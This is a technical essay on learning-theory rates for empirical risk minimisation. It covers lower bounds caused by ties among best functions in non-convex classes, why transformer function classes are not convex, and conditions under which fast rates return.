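*Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm* (Mendelson, 2008) uses targets of this kind to show that ERM over small classes in general can have only the slow rate. The labels in this proof are noiseless, with y = T_λ(x), so the only randomness is in which inputs the sample contains. The tied functions must have different losses on some inputs, because otherwise no sample could give the wrong one a lower empirical loss.

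The example with two constants also has a noiseless version. Let x be −1 or +1 with equal probability and let T(x) = x. With f* = +1, the target T_λ is 1 at x = 1 and −1 + 2λ at x = −1. If the sample contains sufficiently more inputs at −1 than at +1, ERM returns the constant −1. For λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this again happens with probability about 0.16.

The proof sets λ to a small multiple of 1/√n and compares f* with its former rival f₁. The excess risk of f₁ is proportional to λ, so it is also of order 1/√n. But the standard deviation of f₁'s excess loss on a single example does not shrink with λ, so the average excess loss over the sample fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√n too. By the central limit theorem, the training loss of f₁ is lower than that of f* by some constant over √n with probability at least 1/4. In the noiseless two-constants problem with n = 10,000 and λ = 0.0025,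 f₁ has an excess risk of 0.01, but in about one sample in four its training loss is at least 0.017 lower than that of f*.

ERM must then return a function that beats f* on training loss by at least as much. That function need not be f₁. In a large class it could be very close to f*, and the proof has to rule this out. A function with excess risk at most r has squared distance at most r/λ from f*. If r is a very small multiple of 1/√n, then r/λ is a small constant, whatever n is. Mendelson assumes that F is small in the sense that a central limit theorem holds uniformly over it. Among functions this close to f*, the fluctuations in training loss are then only a small fraction of 1/√n. With probability at least 5/6, none of these functions beats f* by even half the required margin.

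Both events occur with probability at least 1/4 + 5/6 − 1 = 1/12. In that case, ERM returns a function with excess risk above r, which is of order 1/√n. The constant depends on the class, the loss and the target T, but not on n once n is large enough. Mendelson proves the result for squared loss and, more generally, for any loss |f(x) − y|ᵖ with p ≥ 2.

The target T_λ depends on the sample size because λ does. For a fixed λ, the squared distance is at most 1/λ times the excess risk. The Bernstein condition therefore holds with a constant of 16M²/λ, where M again bounds predictions and labels, and the fast-rate argument for a small class gives a bound of order log n/(λn). If λ shrinks as 1/√n, this bound is no better than the slow rate. Mendelson also notes that the target responsible for the slow rate changes with the sample size. *Obtaining fast error rates in nonconvex situations* (Mendelson,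 2008) proves the fast rate for every reasonable fixed target, even when the class is not convex. Mehta and Williamson (2014), in *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates*, point out that the constants in the best upper bounds they knew of also grow without limit as the target approaches a tie.

### Ties among many functions

Two tied functions are enough for the slow rate, and ties among more functions make the constant worse. *Sharper lower bounds on the performance of the empirical risk minimization algorithm* (Lecué and Mendelson, 2010) extends the argument from a pair to the whole set of tied functions. ERM favours whichever of them does best on the sample, so the lower bound is proportional to the expected maximum of a set of normal variables with the same covariances as the excess losses. If M tied functions have uncorrelated losses with equal variance, this maximum is 0.56 standard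 deviations for M = 2, 1.54 for M = 10 and 3.24 for M = 1,000. For large M it grows as √(2 log M). The bound holds at full strength only if one of the tied functions is isolated from the rest of the class. Otherwise it is weakened by an extra factor, which Lecué and Mendelson suspect is an artefact of the proof.

Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by mirror averaging*, show that the same growth affects every method that selects one function from a finite set. In their example, each observation is a list of M independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. All have mean zero except one, whose mean is (σ/2)·√(log M/n), and the learner has to identify it. Choosing any other variable gives an excess risk equal to that mean.

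When M = 1,000, the special variable is 1.3 standard deviations above zero after averaging n observations. The largest of the other 999 averages is typically more than 3 standard deviations above zero, so picking the largest average usually fails. Juditsky and colleagues prove that no selection rule has a worst-case expected excess risk below a constant times σ√(log M/n). ERM achieves this order, so the textbook √(log M/n) bound for selection cannot be improved in general.

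Penalising some functions more than others, a common way to choose between models, does not restore the fast rate. *Sparse Estimation by Exponential Weighting* (2011) proves a lower bound of the same order in regression for any selector based on penalised ERM.

The distribution that produces the slow rate still depends on n. In *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) compare worst-case and fixed-distribution guarantees for a class of M functions under squared loss, with predictions and labels between 0 and 1. In the worst case, every proper learner, even a randomised one, has an expected excess risk of at least order √(log M/n). For a fixed distribution, let Δ be the smallest positive excess risk among the M functions. The probability that ERM returns anything other than a best function is then at most M·exp(−Δ²n/8). With M =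 1,000 and Δ = 0.01, this bound is 1% at about 920,000 examples and one in ten million at twice that number. Below about 550,000 examples, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

### The lower bound for every proper learner

Mendelson's theorem applies only to ERM, and other proper learners might do better when the labels are noiseless. For example, in the noiseless two-constants problem, a learner given the input distribution (both inputs equally likely) could identify the better constant from a single label at x = −1.

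Noisy labels close this loophole. Let f₁ and f₂ be tied for the target T, at distance d from each other, and consider two possible targets:

(1 − λ)T + λf₁ and (1 − λ)T + λf₂

The identity above implies that any f in F has excess risk at least λ·E(f − f₁)² under one target and at least λ·E(f − f₂)² under the other. These two bounds sum to at least λd²/2 because no function is close to both f₁ and f₂. A learner that cannot distinguish the two targets must therefore have excess risk of order λd² on at least one of them.

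The last step is to make the two targets hard to tell apart. Let every label be either −B or B, with probabilities chosen so that the average label at each x is T(x), where B is at least twice the largest absolute value of T or any prediction. The two targets differ by λ(f₁ − f₂), so n examples cannot distinguish them reliably if λ is about B/(d√n). Substituting this value gives a lower bound of order Bd/√n on the worst-case excess risk.

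The argument uses properness only to ensure that the bracket in the identity is nonnegative. A function outside F can be closer to T than f₁ and f₂ are, which is why the bound does not apply to mixtures. The argument also needs T to be bounded, since otherwise no finite B works. This requirement turned out to be the weak point in the original theorem.

In 1998, Lee and colleagues stated their lower bound on sample complexity, of order ln(1/δ)/ε², for every class whose closure is not convex under some distribution of the inputs. The closure is the class together with the limits of its functions. For the class of two constants, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, a proper learner needs about 430,000 examples to rule out a mean just large enough for a mistake to add more than ε to the expected loss. ERM over the interval needs about 380 examples to come within ε of the best constant in the interval.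 For ε = 0.001, the numbers are 43 million and 3,800.

The 1998 proof first argued that a non-convex class always has a bounded target with a tie, then derived the slow rate from that tie. Mendelson and Williamson (2002), in *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes*, found a gap in the proof but did not settle whether the theorem was true. They also showed that most targets allow fast rates even in a non-convex class, with bounds that depend on how far the target is from those with ties.

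Mendelson's 2008 paper located the error in the step that infers from non-convexity that some bounded target has a tie, meaning more than one best function in F. The step from a tie to the slow rate is still valid. If F is compact and bounded and some bounded label distribution has such a tie, then no proper learner has a uniform rate faster than 1/√n over labels in that range. The original proof shows only that a bad distribution exists for each learner and sample size, whereas Mendelson's construction for ERM gives the target explicitly.

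Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (2008), in *Correction to “The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss”*, accept the criticism and credit Mendelson with pointing out the error. They cite a known theorem that for every closed, totally bounded, non-convex set of functions, some function has two best approximations in the set. A set is totally bounded if its covering number is finite at every accuracy. They could not show that a bounded function with this property always exists, so the theorem alone does not provide the bounded target that the proof needs.

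The repair works for finite-dimensional classes, in which every function is a linear combination of the same finite list of functions. Projecting a target with a tie onto the space spanned by the class lowers its squared distance to every member of F by the same amount, so the tie remains. The projected target is bounded because it is a finite combination of bounded functions. The corrected theorem therefore covers any totally bounded, finite-dimensional class with bounded predictions and a non-convex closure.

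A class with finitely many parameters can still be infinite-dimensional. The functions θˣ, with x between 1 and 2 and θ between 0 and 1, have one parameter, but no finite set of functions spans them all. Under the correction, the lower bound also holds for such a class if restricting it to some finite set of inputs gives a class with a non-convex closure. This works because a distribution can put all its weight on those inputs, and functions on m points form a space of at most m dimensions.

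The class θˣ qualifies because its predictions at the inputs 1 and 2 form an arc of a parabola. With equal weight on the two inputs, a target of −0.125 at x = 1 and 0.875 at x = 2 is equally far from θ = 0 and θ = 0.5, and no θ in the range is closer. Every such tie for this arc requires a negative average label at x = 1, although all the predictions lie between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees only that some bounded range of labels produces the slow rate, and that range may be wider than the range of the predictions.

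Lee and colleagues report that the finite-input condition covers all the examples in their original paper, including linear combinations of a fixed number of linear threshold functions. Such a combination is a small neural network with one hidden layer. After the correction, the original claim remains unproved for infinite-dimensional classes whose non-convexity does not appear on any finite set of inputs.

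## Why transformer classes are not convex

The corrected theorem of Lee and colleagues covers small networks of threshold units. A transformer has more parts, and some of them give a convex class when the rest stay fixed, but training the parts together destroys convexity.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches, and represents each token by a list of D numbers. Stack these lists as the rows of a matrix X. An attention head first computes a score for every pair of tokens:

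S = (XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ/√k

W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, with k columns each, and the entry Sᵢⱼ says how relevant token j is to token i. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Sᵢₗ)

For token i, the head returns the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼW_V, where W_V is the value matrix, and multiplies it by an output matrix W_O. A layer with h heads adds up their results. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, rewrite the layer in terms of two products per head, A = W_QW_Kᵀ/√k and B = W_VW_O:

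MultiHead(X) = Σᵢ softmax(XAᵢXᵀ)XBᵢ

A feed-forward layer then processes each token vector z separately, as ReLU(zW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where ReLU(t) is the larger of t and 0. An attention layer and a feed-forward layer together make a block. Most models also add each layer's input to its output (a residual connection) and rescale the token vectors (layer normalisation). After the last block, a linear readout turns the token vectors into a prediction. Each choice of the number of blocks, the number of heads and the matrix sizes defines one function class.

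### Linear parts in a non-linear whole

If we freeze everything except the readout, the prediction is linear in the readout weights. If a linear readout directly follows the attention layer, the prediction is also linear in the value matrix when everything else is frozen. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) uses this linearity to prove that log loss is convex in the value matrix with everything else fixed. The sum of two heads with the same scores is also a single head, whose matrix B is the sum of theirs. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) includes this rule.

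Each setting of the frozen parameters gives a linear space of functions, and the full class is the union of these spaces. Such unions are rarely convex. For example, given two distinct lines through the origin, the midpoint between a nonzero point on one and a nonzero point on the other lies on neither line.

Softmax is one reason transformer classes are not convex. A class is convex only if, for any two of its functions, one set of parameters reproduces their average on every input. Softmax averaging doesn't guarantee this. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) shows that the possible outputs of a head fill the convex hull of the value vectors, but only for a single fixed input.

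If two tokens' scores differ by sz, where z is a feature of the input and s is a trained parameter, the first token gets weight 1/(1 + exp(−sz)). A head with s = 0 always gives it weight 0.5. A head with s = 4 gives it 0.982 at z = 1 and 0.9997 at z = 2. The average of the two heads' weights is therefore 0.741 at z = 1 and 0.750 at z = 2. A single head that matches the average at z = 1 has s = 1.05, and its weight at z = 2 is 0.891 instead of 0.750.

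Even with frozen attention weights, the class can fail to be convex because each head multiplies its value matrix W_V by an output matrix. If W_V has one column, every row of the product B is a multiple of the same row. Such a head can copy the first coordinate of a two-dimensional token, or the second, but it can't return half of each, which is the average of those two functions.

The class is not convex without softmax either. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, study heads that use the raw scores as weights. They prove that the functions of one such layer form a closed set that is not a smooth manifold, apart from some degenerate sizes. Multiplying a function in this set by any number gives another function in the set. A convex set with that property is a linear space, which is smooth, so this set is not convex. For tokens with two coordinates and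 a head with one output per token, the set has dimension 5, while sums of two such heads fill a linear space of dimension 6.

Depth is another obstacle, because later blocks apply non-linear functions to the outputs of earlier blocks. To average the outputs of two deep networks, a single network must preserve both computations until the readout. It can do this by running them side by side, but that roughly doubles the width and requires normalising the two halves separately.

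For a softmax attention layer, a cleverer construction generally cannot avoid the doubling. Tran, Vo and colleagues prove that heads with different matrices A are linearly independent, meaning that if a sum of them is zero on all sequences of all lengths, then every B is zero. Suppose the average of two h-head layers involves 2h different matrices A, each with a non-zero B. If a layer with fewer than 2h heads computed the same function, subtracting it would leave at least one original head whose A does not appear in the smaller layer. By the theorem, that head's B would be zero, which contradicts the assumption, so the average needs all 2h heads. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extends the independence theorem to rotary position encodings, which many current language models use to represent token order.

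The same paper also tests averaging weights instead of outputs. Reordering the heads of a layer changes its weights but not its function, so the paper aligns two trained networks before measuring the loss along the straight line between their weights. The loss stayed low along this line when only the first attention layer was retrained. When the full model was retrained, the loss stayed low only on small data sets, and the paper found no low-loss path on ImageNet or WikiText-103. Even where such a path exists, it does not make the class convex.

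### One head on two tokens

The smallest attention class with a slow rate has two parameters. The input consists of two tokens, x₁ and x₂, each a single number. Let the scores depend only on position, so that the head puts a weight p on the first token and 1 − p on the second whatever their values. The readout multiplies the result by any number w:

f(x₁, x₂) = w·(p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₂) = u·x₁ + v·x₂

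Since p and 1 − p are both positive, u and v always have the same sign. Softmax weights can get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 but never reach them, so the class, with its limits included, consists of all pairs with uv ≥ 0. These pairs fill two opposite quadrants. The functions x₁ and −x₂ belong to the class, but their average, (x₁ − x₂)/2, does not.

Suppose the tokens are independent and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The squared distance between two functions is then the squared distance between their points (u, v). The target x₁ − x₂ is the point (1, −1). The two closest functions in the class are x₁, at (1, 0), and −x₂, at (0, −1), which are both at distance 1 from the target.

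Now suppose the target shifts slightly, to 1.01x₁ − x₂, and the labels include noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The best function in the class is 1.01x₁, with approximation error 1. The best function that uses only the second token is −x₂, with approximation error 1.01² = 1.0201. Choosing the wrong token therefore adds 0.0201 to the error.

ERM compares two regressions, one on each token. The regression on x₁ fits better if the average of x₁y over the sample is larger in size than the average of x₂y. The difference between these sizes is

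0.01·(1 + c) + (average of (x₁ + x₂)·noise),

where c is the sample average of x₁x₂. With n = 10,000, c is typically about 0.01, so the first term is close to 0.01. The second has standard deviation √2/100, or 0.0141, because (x₁ + x₂)² averages 2. ERM picks the wrong token when the sum is negative, which happens with probability Φ(−0.71), or about 0.24.

The wrong choice adds 0.24 × 0.0201, or about 0.0048, to the expected excess risk. Estimating the one coefficient adds another 0.0002, because the omitted token acts as extra noise. The total is about 0.0050.

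With two heads, u and v can take any values, so the class is the whole plane. ERM becomes ordinary least squares with two coefficients, and its expected excess risk is about 2/n, or 0.0002. That is 25 times smaller, even though the class is larger, and the approximation error falls from 1 to zero.

With a million examples and the target 1.001x₁ − x₂, the expected excess risk is about 0.00048 for one head and 0.000002 for two heads. As with the two constants, the slow rate appears only because the target gets closer to the tie as n grows.

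If we bound w, the class satisfies the conditions of Lee and colleagues' corrected theorem, so in the worst case every learner that must output a single head has the slow rate over some bounded range of labels.

The example illustrates the mechanism but does not model a real transformer. Adding a feed-forward layer, or letting the attention scores depend on the tokens' values, would give the model other ways to fit x₁ − x₂. That would remove this tie, but a larger class can have ties at other targets.

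### Theorems for networks of fixed size

*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves that feed-forward networks of any fixed architecture with at least one hidden layer form a non-convex class. If the activation function is locally Lipschitz, meaning that it has bounded slope on every bounded interval (as ReLU does), the class can be convex only if the activation is a polynomial, and no commonly used activation is a polynomial.

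With a polynomial activation, the network's width can determine whether the class is convex. With one input and the activation t², a single hidden unit computes functions of the form a(wx + b)² + c. This class contains (x + 1)² and −x², but not their average, x + ½. With two hidden units, the class consists of all polynomials of degree at most two, so it is convex. For the activation tᵐ, Petersen and colleagues find that the class is convex exactly when there are at least m hidden units.

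Their proof for other activations compares the number of parameters with the number of linearly independent functions. Here is a short version. Suppose a class has p parameters and contains the zero function and p + 1 linearly independent functions. Choose p + 1 inputs on which the predictions of these functions are linearly independent. The predictions of each function in the class on these inputs form a point in p + 1 dimensions. If the class were convex, these points would include a simplex with corners at zero and at the points for the p + 1 chosen functions, and this simplex has positive volume. But a locally Lipschitz map from p parameters into p + 1 dimensions covers zero volume, just as a curve covers no area, so the class is not convex.

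For feed-forward networks, Petersen and colleagues get infinitely many independent functions by shifting the input. For attention, the independence theorem of Tran, Vo and colleagues shows that each new matrix A gives a head that is independent of all the others, so there are again infinitely many independent functions. A softmax attention layer with a linear readout also has finitely many parameters, depends on them smoothly and can output zero, so its class is not convex for any fixed number of heads.

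In this version, if we restrict the weights to a closed, bounded range that still contains infinitely many matrices A, the predictions on the chosen inputs form a closed, bounded set that is not convex. This satisfies the finite-input condition of Lee and colleagues, so the slow lower bound applies to every proper learner over this attention class.

Adding blocks does not make the class convex in a network with residual connections and no layer normalisation. Setting the other layers' output weights to zero makes those layers pass their input through unchanged, so the deeper class still contains infinitely many independent functions. With layer normalisation, the same counting argument applies if the class contains more than p independent functions, but the theorem about heads does not by itself prove that it does.

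The counting argument is limited evidence about actual training. For a model with a billion parameters, it gives a distribution on a billion and one inputs but does not measure how far the class is from convex on them. Classes can also be non-convex for other reasons. The one-head class is an example, since it has two parameters and only two independent functions, so the counting argument does not apply to it.

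When the weights are unbounded, the class is not even approximately convex. Petersen and colleagues show that for common activations, including ReLU and the sigmoid, averages of networks can lie arbitrarily far from the class. For example, a single head can compute either 2t·x₁ or −2t·x₂, but their average, t(x₁ − x₂), is at distance t from the class, and t can be as large as we like. Bounding the weights bounds this distance but leaves the class non-convex.

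The paper also describes a side effect of omitting the limits. If the Bayes predictor has no best approximation in the class, the weights of networks that come ever closer to minimising the training loss must grow without bound as the sample grows. The same happens with the single head, which can approach 1.01x₁ only as p approaches 1. The difference between its two scores therefore keeps growing, from 4.6 at p = 0.99 to 9.2 at p = 0.9999.

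### Freezing the queries and keys

The most direct way to regain convexity is to train only parameters in which the model is linear. *What can a Single Attention Layer Learn?* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) analyses a layer with M heads that uses ReLU instead of softmax. The query-key matrices are random and frozen, and only the value matrices are trained. The model is linear in the value matrices, so its class is convex, and so is its training objective for any convex loss.

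The price is a large number of heads. The targets in their theory are averages over tokens of a function F(x₀, xᵢ), where x₀ is a query token and the xᵢ are the other tokens. A quantity B measures the complexity of F and grows quickly with the degree of the polynomials it contains. With failure probability δ, their bound on the excess risk relative to the best such target is of order

√B·(√(1/n) + √(d²/(δM))),

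up to logarithms, where d is the size of a token. For fixed δ, the second term matches the first when M is about d²n. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, that means a million heads and 11 million trainable values. The class is convex, yet a bound of parameters divided by examples would be 1,100, which is useless. A fast rate would need an argument based on local complexity, and Fu and colleagues instead bound the largest gap between training loss and risk, for losses that need not have the curvature of squared loss.

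The bound also requires many examples for some targets. For the average of (x₀·xᵢ)^q, its first term is √((4d)^q/n), omitting factors polynomial in q. With d = 10 and the remaining constants set to one, reducing this term to 0.1 takes 160,000 examples for q = 2 and 6.4 million for q = 3.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, measured how much performance full transformers lose through freezing. They compared a standard model with two others. One keeps its query and key weights at their random starting values, and the other, MixiT, uses random attention weights that do not depend on the input.

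| Model | Log perplexity, Wikitext-103 (lower is better) | Log perplexity, Fineweb-edu | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.78 | 3.05 | 100% |
| Frozen queries and keys | 3.07 | 3.16 | 97% |
| MixiT | 3.73 | 4.08 | 11% |

Freezing queries and keys reduces performance surprisingly little in these models. But their embeddings, values and feed-forward layers still train, so their classes are not convex, and the results understate how much performance a convex class would lose. A convex deep model would have to freeze most of those parts too. When Dong and colleagues froze only the feed-forward layers, accuracy on a task of memorising random pairs fell from 100% to 19%.

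### Staying close to the starting point

A smooth network is approximately linear in its parameters near any starting point θ₀:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

If the linear approximation were exact, the functions with θ in a ball around θ₀ would form a convex class. The approximation becomes more accurate as width grows. Suppose each of m heads contributes to the output with a factor 1/√m, and training moves each head's parameters by about 1/√m. The linear changes are then of size 1/m per head and can add up to order 1, while the quadratic changes are of size 1/m^(3/2) per head and add up to at most order 1/√m. This near-linear setting is called the kernel regime.

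Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, carry this out for one layer with real softmax attention. After each step of gradient descent, they project the parameters back into a small neighbourhood of the random starting point. For noiseless labels from a suitable class of targets, the training loss after τ steps is at most of order

D²/√τ + √(D·log(n/δ)/m) + √(D³/m),

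where D is the token size d plus a logarithmic term in m, and δ is again a failure probability. The last term is the linearisation error. With d = 10 and constants set to one, bringing it down to 0.1 takes about two million heads. If an error of the same size carried over to the excess risk, keeping it below 1/n would take about D³n² heads.

The number of heads needed to reach a given training loss grows only logarithmically with n, which improves on earlier results. The main drawback is that the queries and keys hardly change during training, so the model works with nearly random features, much like the frozen model.

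Width alone does not put a transformer in this regime. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) derives a limit with infinitely many heads in which the features still change during training. Some other scalings make the theory easier by removing what is interesting about attention. For example, Arda and colleagues point out that dividing the scores by m instead of √m makes the softmax weights uniform in the limit, so attention just averages the tokens.

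### Adding heads until the class is convex

The average of two h-head layers is a layer with 2h heads, so a class with no limit on the number of heads is closed under averaging. A limit on total size, rather than on the number of heads, can then keep the class small.

*A Convex Relaxation Approach to Generalization Analysis for Parallel Positively Homogeneous Networks* (Tadipatri, Haeffele and colleagues, 2024) assigns each function the lowest total penalty of any set of heads, of any size, that produces it. Each head's penalty must scale in proportion to its output. Suppose f has a penalty of 2 and g has a penalty of 4. Halving the outputs of both sets of heads halves their penalties to 1 and 2, so combining the sets produces (f + g)/2 with a penalty of at most 3. The functions whose penalty is at most some fixed amount therefore form a convex class.

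Tadipatri and colleagues use the convex problem to analyse the original one. Their bound has a term that becomes zero when training finds a global optimum, and a statistical term that depends on the ratio of parameters to examples. The result for softmax attention is narrow because it assumes normally distributed inputs and a target that is a linear function of those inputs.

For attention without softmax, a finite number of heads is enough. *Unraveling Attention via Convex Duality* (Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues, 2022) proves that training a layer with raw scores and a penalty on squared weights is equivalent to a convex problem once the layer has at least min(d², dc) heads, where c is the number of outputs per token. For d = 2 and c = 1, the layer needs two heads, the same number that filled the six-dimensional space above. For d = c = 512, it needs 262,144 heads, and the convex problem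 has about 69 billion coefficients.

Applying ReLU to the scores makes the number of heads sufficient for Sahiner and colleagues' theorem n times larger, so the class the theorem covers grows with the sample. They call a direct convex analysis of softmax intractable. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) notes that a softmax head cannot reproduce a raw-score head exactly, whereas two ReLU heads can, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. *Convexifying Transformers* (2022) obtains a convex problem, but for a different model, by replacing softmax with a linear operation whose coefficients must form probability distributions.

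Even when the relaxation succeeds, the convex class may be too rich for a rate of 1/n. By a classical bound, the convex hull of a bounded class with p parameters has a log covering number of order at most (1/a)^α at accuracy a, where α = 2p/(p + 2). The formula for rich convex classes that contain the true function then gives a rate of n^(−(p+2)/(2p+2)). This is n^(−0.67) for heads with two parameters each and n^(−0.505) for heads with 100 each, which is hardly better than the slow rate of n^(−0.5).

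## Conditions on the data that restore fast rates

In a non-convex class, the slow rate appears only when the target is close to a tie. An assumption that keeps the target away from ties can therefore restore the fast rate without changing the class or ERM. For transformers, it is hard to know whether text satisfies any such assumption.

### When the class contains the Bayes predictor

In a well-specified class, f* is the Bayes predictor, so R(f) − R(f*) = E(f − f*)² whether or not the class is convex. If predictions and labels lie between −M and M, the fast-rate argument for convex classes therefore applies unchanged, and ERM over N functions has the same excess-risk bound, of order M²·log N/n.

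The one-head class is a good test because its functions u·x₁ + v·x₂ fill two opposite quadrants that meet only at the origin. If the labels are pure noise with variance 1, the target is the origin. ERM returns the point of the two quadrants closest to the least-squares estimate, whose coordinates each have a variance of about 1/n. Half the time, the estimate lies in one of the quadrants and ERM returns it unchanged. Otherwise, ERM sets the coordinate with the smaller absolute value to zero. The expected excess risk is about 1.8/n, slightly less than the 2/n of least squares over the whole plane.

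We can use text to show that a model class is misspecified, but not to confirm that it is well-specified. If a larger model predicts held-out text better than every model of a given size, the smaller class does not contain the Bayes predictor. In practice, we only see larger models beat the small models that training found, which may not be the best of their size. This evidence is indirect, but all of it suggests misspecification.

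### Comparing ERM with the Bayes predictor

In a misspecified class, the equality still holds if we replace f* with the Bayes predictor f_B. The difference in loss between f and f_B therefore has a second moment of at most 16M² times its mean, for every f. In *General nonexact oracle inequalities for classes with a subexponential envelope*, Lecué and Mendelson (2012) call this kind of property a margin assumption and distinguish it from the Bernstein condition, which makes the same comparison with f*. For squared loss and bounded data, the margin assumption always holds, but the Bernstein condition can fail.

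The margin assumption is enough for a bound with a remainder of order 1/n. Write D(f) for R(f) − R(f_B), so that D(f*) is the approximation error A. By Bernstein's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss difference on the sample is within

D(f)/3 + 30M²L/n

of D(f) for all N functions at once, where L = log(2N/δ). ERM fits the sample at least as well as f* does, so (2/3)·D(f̂) is at most (4/3)·A + 60M²L/n. Multiplying by 3/2 gives

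D(f̂) ≤ 2A + 90M²L/n.

This oracle inequality is non-sharp because it multiplies the approximation error by a factor greater than 1. If we replace 1/3 with a smaller number a, the factor becomes (1 + a)/(1 − a) and the remainder grows to order M²L/(an).

The two-constants example shows why this does not contradict the lower bounds. When y has mean 0.01, the approximation errors of the constants +1 and −1 are 0.9801 and 1.0201, respectively. Twice 0.9801 is 1.96, which exceeds both errors, so the inequality holds whichever constant ERM returns. It can rule out −1 only if the factor is below 1.041, which requires a to be about 0.02 and makes the remainder much larger.

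ERM does not depend on a, so we can also choose a to minimise the bound on the ordinary excess risk. Subtracting A from both sides leaves about 2aA + K/(an), where K is of order M²L. The best a gives 2√(2AK/n), which shrinks at the slow rate 1/√n but is proportional to √A. If the approximation error is 100 times smaller, this term is 10 times smaller, and once A is below K/n the bound is of order 1/n. Non-convexity therefore does little harm when the class nearly contains the Bayes predictor.

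Lecué and Mendelson's own inequality puts the factor on the whole risk of f*, noise included. For M functions and bounded data, ERM satisfies

R(f̂) ≤ (1 + ε)·R(f*) + (a constant)·(x + log M)/(εn)

with probability at least 1 − 8e^(−x). With ε = 0, the lower bounds for selection rule out a remainder below order √(log M/n) for some classes, so the same procedure has two optimal remainders, one the square of the other. The faster one can be nearly empty. Suppose the noise has variance 1, A is 0.01 and ε is 0.1. The right-hand side is then at least 1.111, which allows an excess of 0.111 over the Bayes risk, eleven times A. In classification, the fast remainder holds even when every label is a fair coin flip and there is nothing to learn. Lecué and Mendelson accordingly regard exact inequalities as more valuable, because subtracting the noise from both sides turns them into bounds on the distance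 to the Bayes predictor.

In theories of regression with deep networks, the factor does not change the rate because the network grows with the sample. Suppose x is a single number, the Bayes predictor has two bounded derivatives, and a network with p parameters approximates it with a squared error of about p⁻⁴. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the remainder is p/n. At n = 100,000, a network with 10 parameters makes both terms 0.0001. A factor of 2 on the approximation error raises the total from 0.0002 to 0.0003, but the rate is still n^(−4/5), the best possible for such functions.

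The best p depends on the smoothness of the Bayes predictor, which the learner does not know. The learner can instead choose p from the data by penalising network size. Bartlett and colleagues show that the selected network's loss then exceeds the Bayes predictor's by at most the minimum, over network sizes, of the approximation error plus three times the penalty. For the small penalties that fast rates allow, their theorem requires a condition at every network size. Excess loss over the best network of that size, measured on the sample, must agree with its true value within a factor of two, up to a small multiple of the penalty. When two networks of the same size nearly tie for best, the penalty must be larger.

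For a network of fixed size, the approximation error A does not shrink as n grows. If A = 0.01, the bound D(f̂) ≤ 2A + 90M²L/n levels off at 0.02, so we cannot tell from it whether ERM finds the best network of that size. For text, we also do not know A, because it depends on how well the best conceivable predictor could predict text.

### Distance from a tie

Mendelson measures how far a target T is from a tie along the ray that starts at f*, the best approximation to T, and passes through T. The number λ* is the distance from f* to the first target with a tie on this ray, divided by the distance from f* to T. A target just short of a tie has λ* slightly above 1.

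For squared loss, we can derive the theorem from the identity for targets between a tie and f*. If T lies a fraction s of the way from the tied target to f*, then the excess risk of every f in F is at least s·E(f − f*)². Here s = 1 − 1/λ*, so

E(f − f*)² ≤ [λ*/(λ* − 1)]·(R(f) − R(f*)).

For bounded data, multiplying by 16M² gives the Bernstein condition. A convex class has no ties, λ* is infinite, and the factor is 1, as in the derivative inequality.

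In the one-head example with target 1.01x₁ − x₂, the best function is f* = 1.01x₁. The ray from f* at (1.01, 0) through the target at (1.01, −1) reaches a tie at (1.01, −1.01), where both coordinates have the same size, so λ* = 1.01 and the factor is 1.01/0.01 = 101. The function −1.01x₂ attains this factor, with a squared distance of 2.0402 from f* and an excess risk of 0.0202.

The next table gives λ* for four targets, together with ERM's expected excess risk when the noise has variance 1.

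| Target | λ* | λ*/(λ* − 1) | Excess risk, n = 10,000 | Excess risk, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 2 | 2 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |
| 1.1x₁ − x₂ | 1.1 | 11 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
| 1.01x₁ − x₂ | 1.01 | 101 | 0.0050 | 0.000002 |
| 1.001x₁ − x₂ | 1.001 | 1,001 | 0.0011 | 0.00048 |

For the target with λ* = 1.01, 100 times as much data cuts the excess risk by a factor of about 2,500, because at a million examples ERM almost never picks the wrong token. In general, the fast bound falls below the slow one once n is well above 1/(λ* − 1)², which is 10,000 for λ* = 1.01 and a million for λ* = 1.001.

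Few targets in this example are close to a tie. If we pick a direction in the (u, v) plane at random, the probability that λ* is below 1.1 is only 3%. This agrees with Mendelson and Williamson's result for most targets. But the plane has only two dimensions, so we can't use the 3% to estimate how common near-ties are in a model with a billion parameters.

Mendelson states the theorem for noiseless targets, a compact class and any loss |f(x) − y|ᵖ with p > 1. The bound on the second moment then uses the excess risk raised to the power min(p/2, 2/p), which equals 1 only for squared loss. For p = 4 the power is 1/2, which gives a rate of n^(−2/3) for small classes. *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* extends the result to noisy labels, again with a constant that depends on the target's distance from targets with several minimisers; the 2014 paper describes this as harder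 to show than the convex case.

An exact tie between best functions can be harmless, as it was for the two constants. *Fast learning rates with heavy-tailed losses* (2016) allows finitely many best functions but requires the risk to rise at a minimum rate around each.

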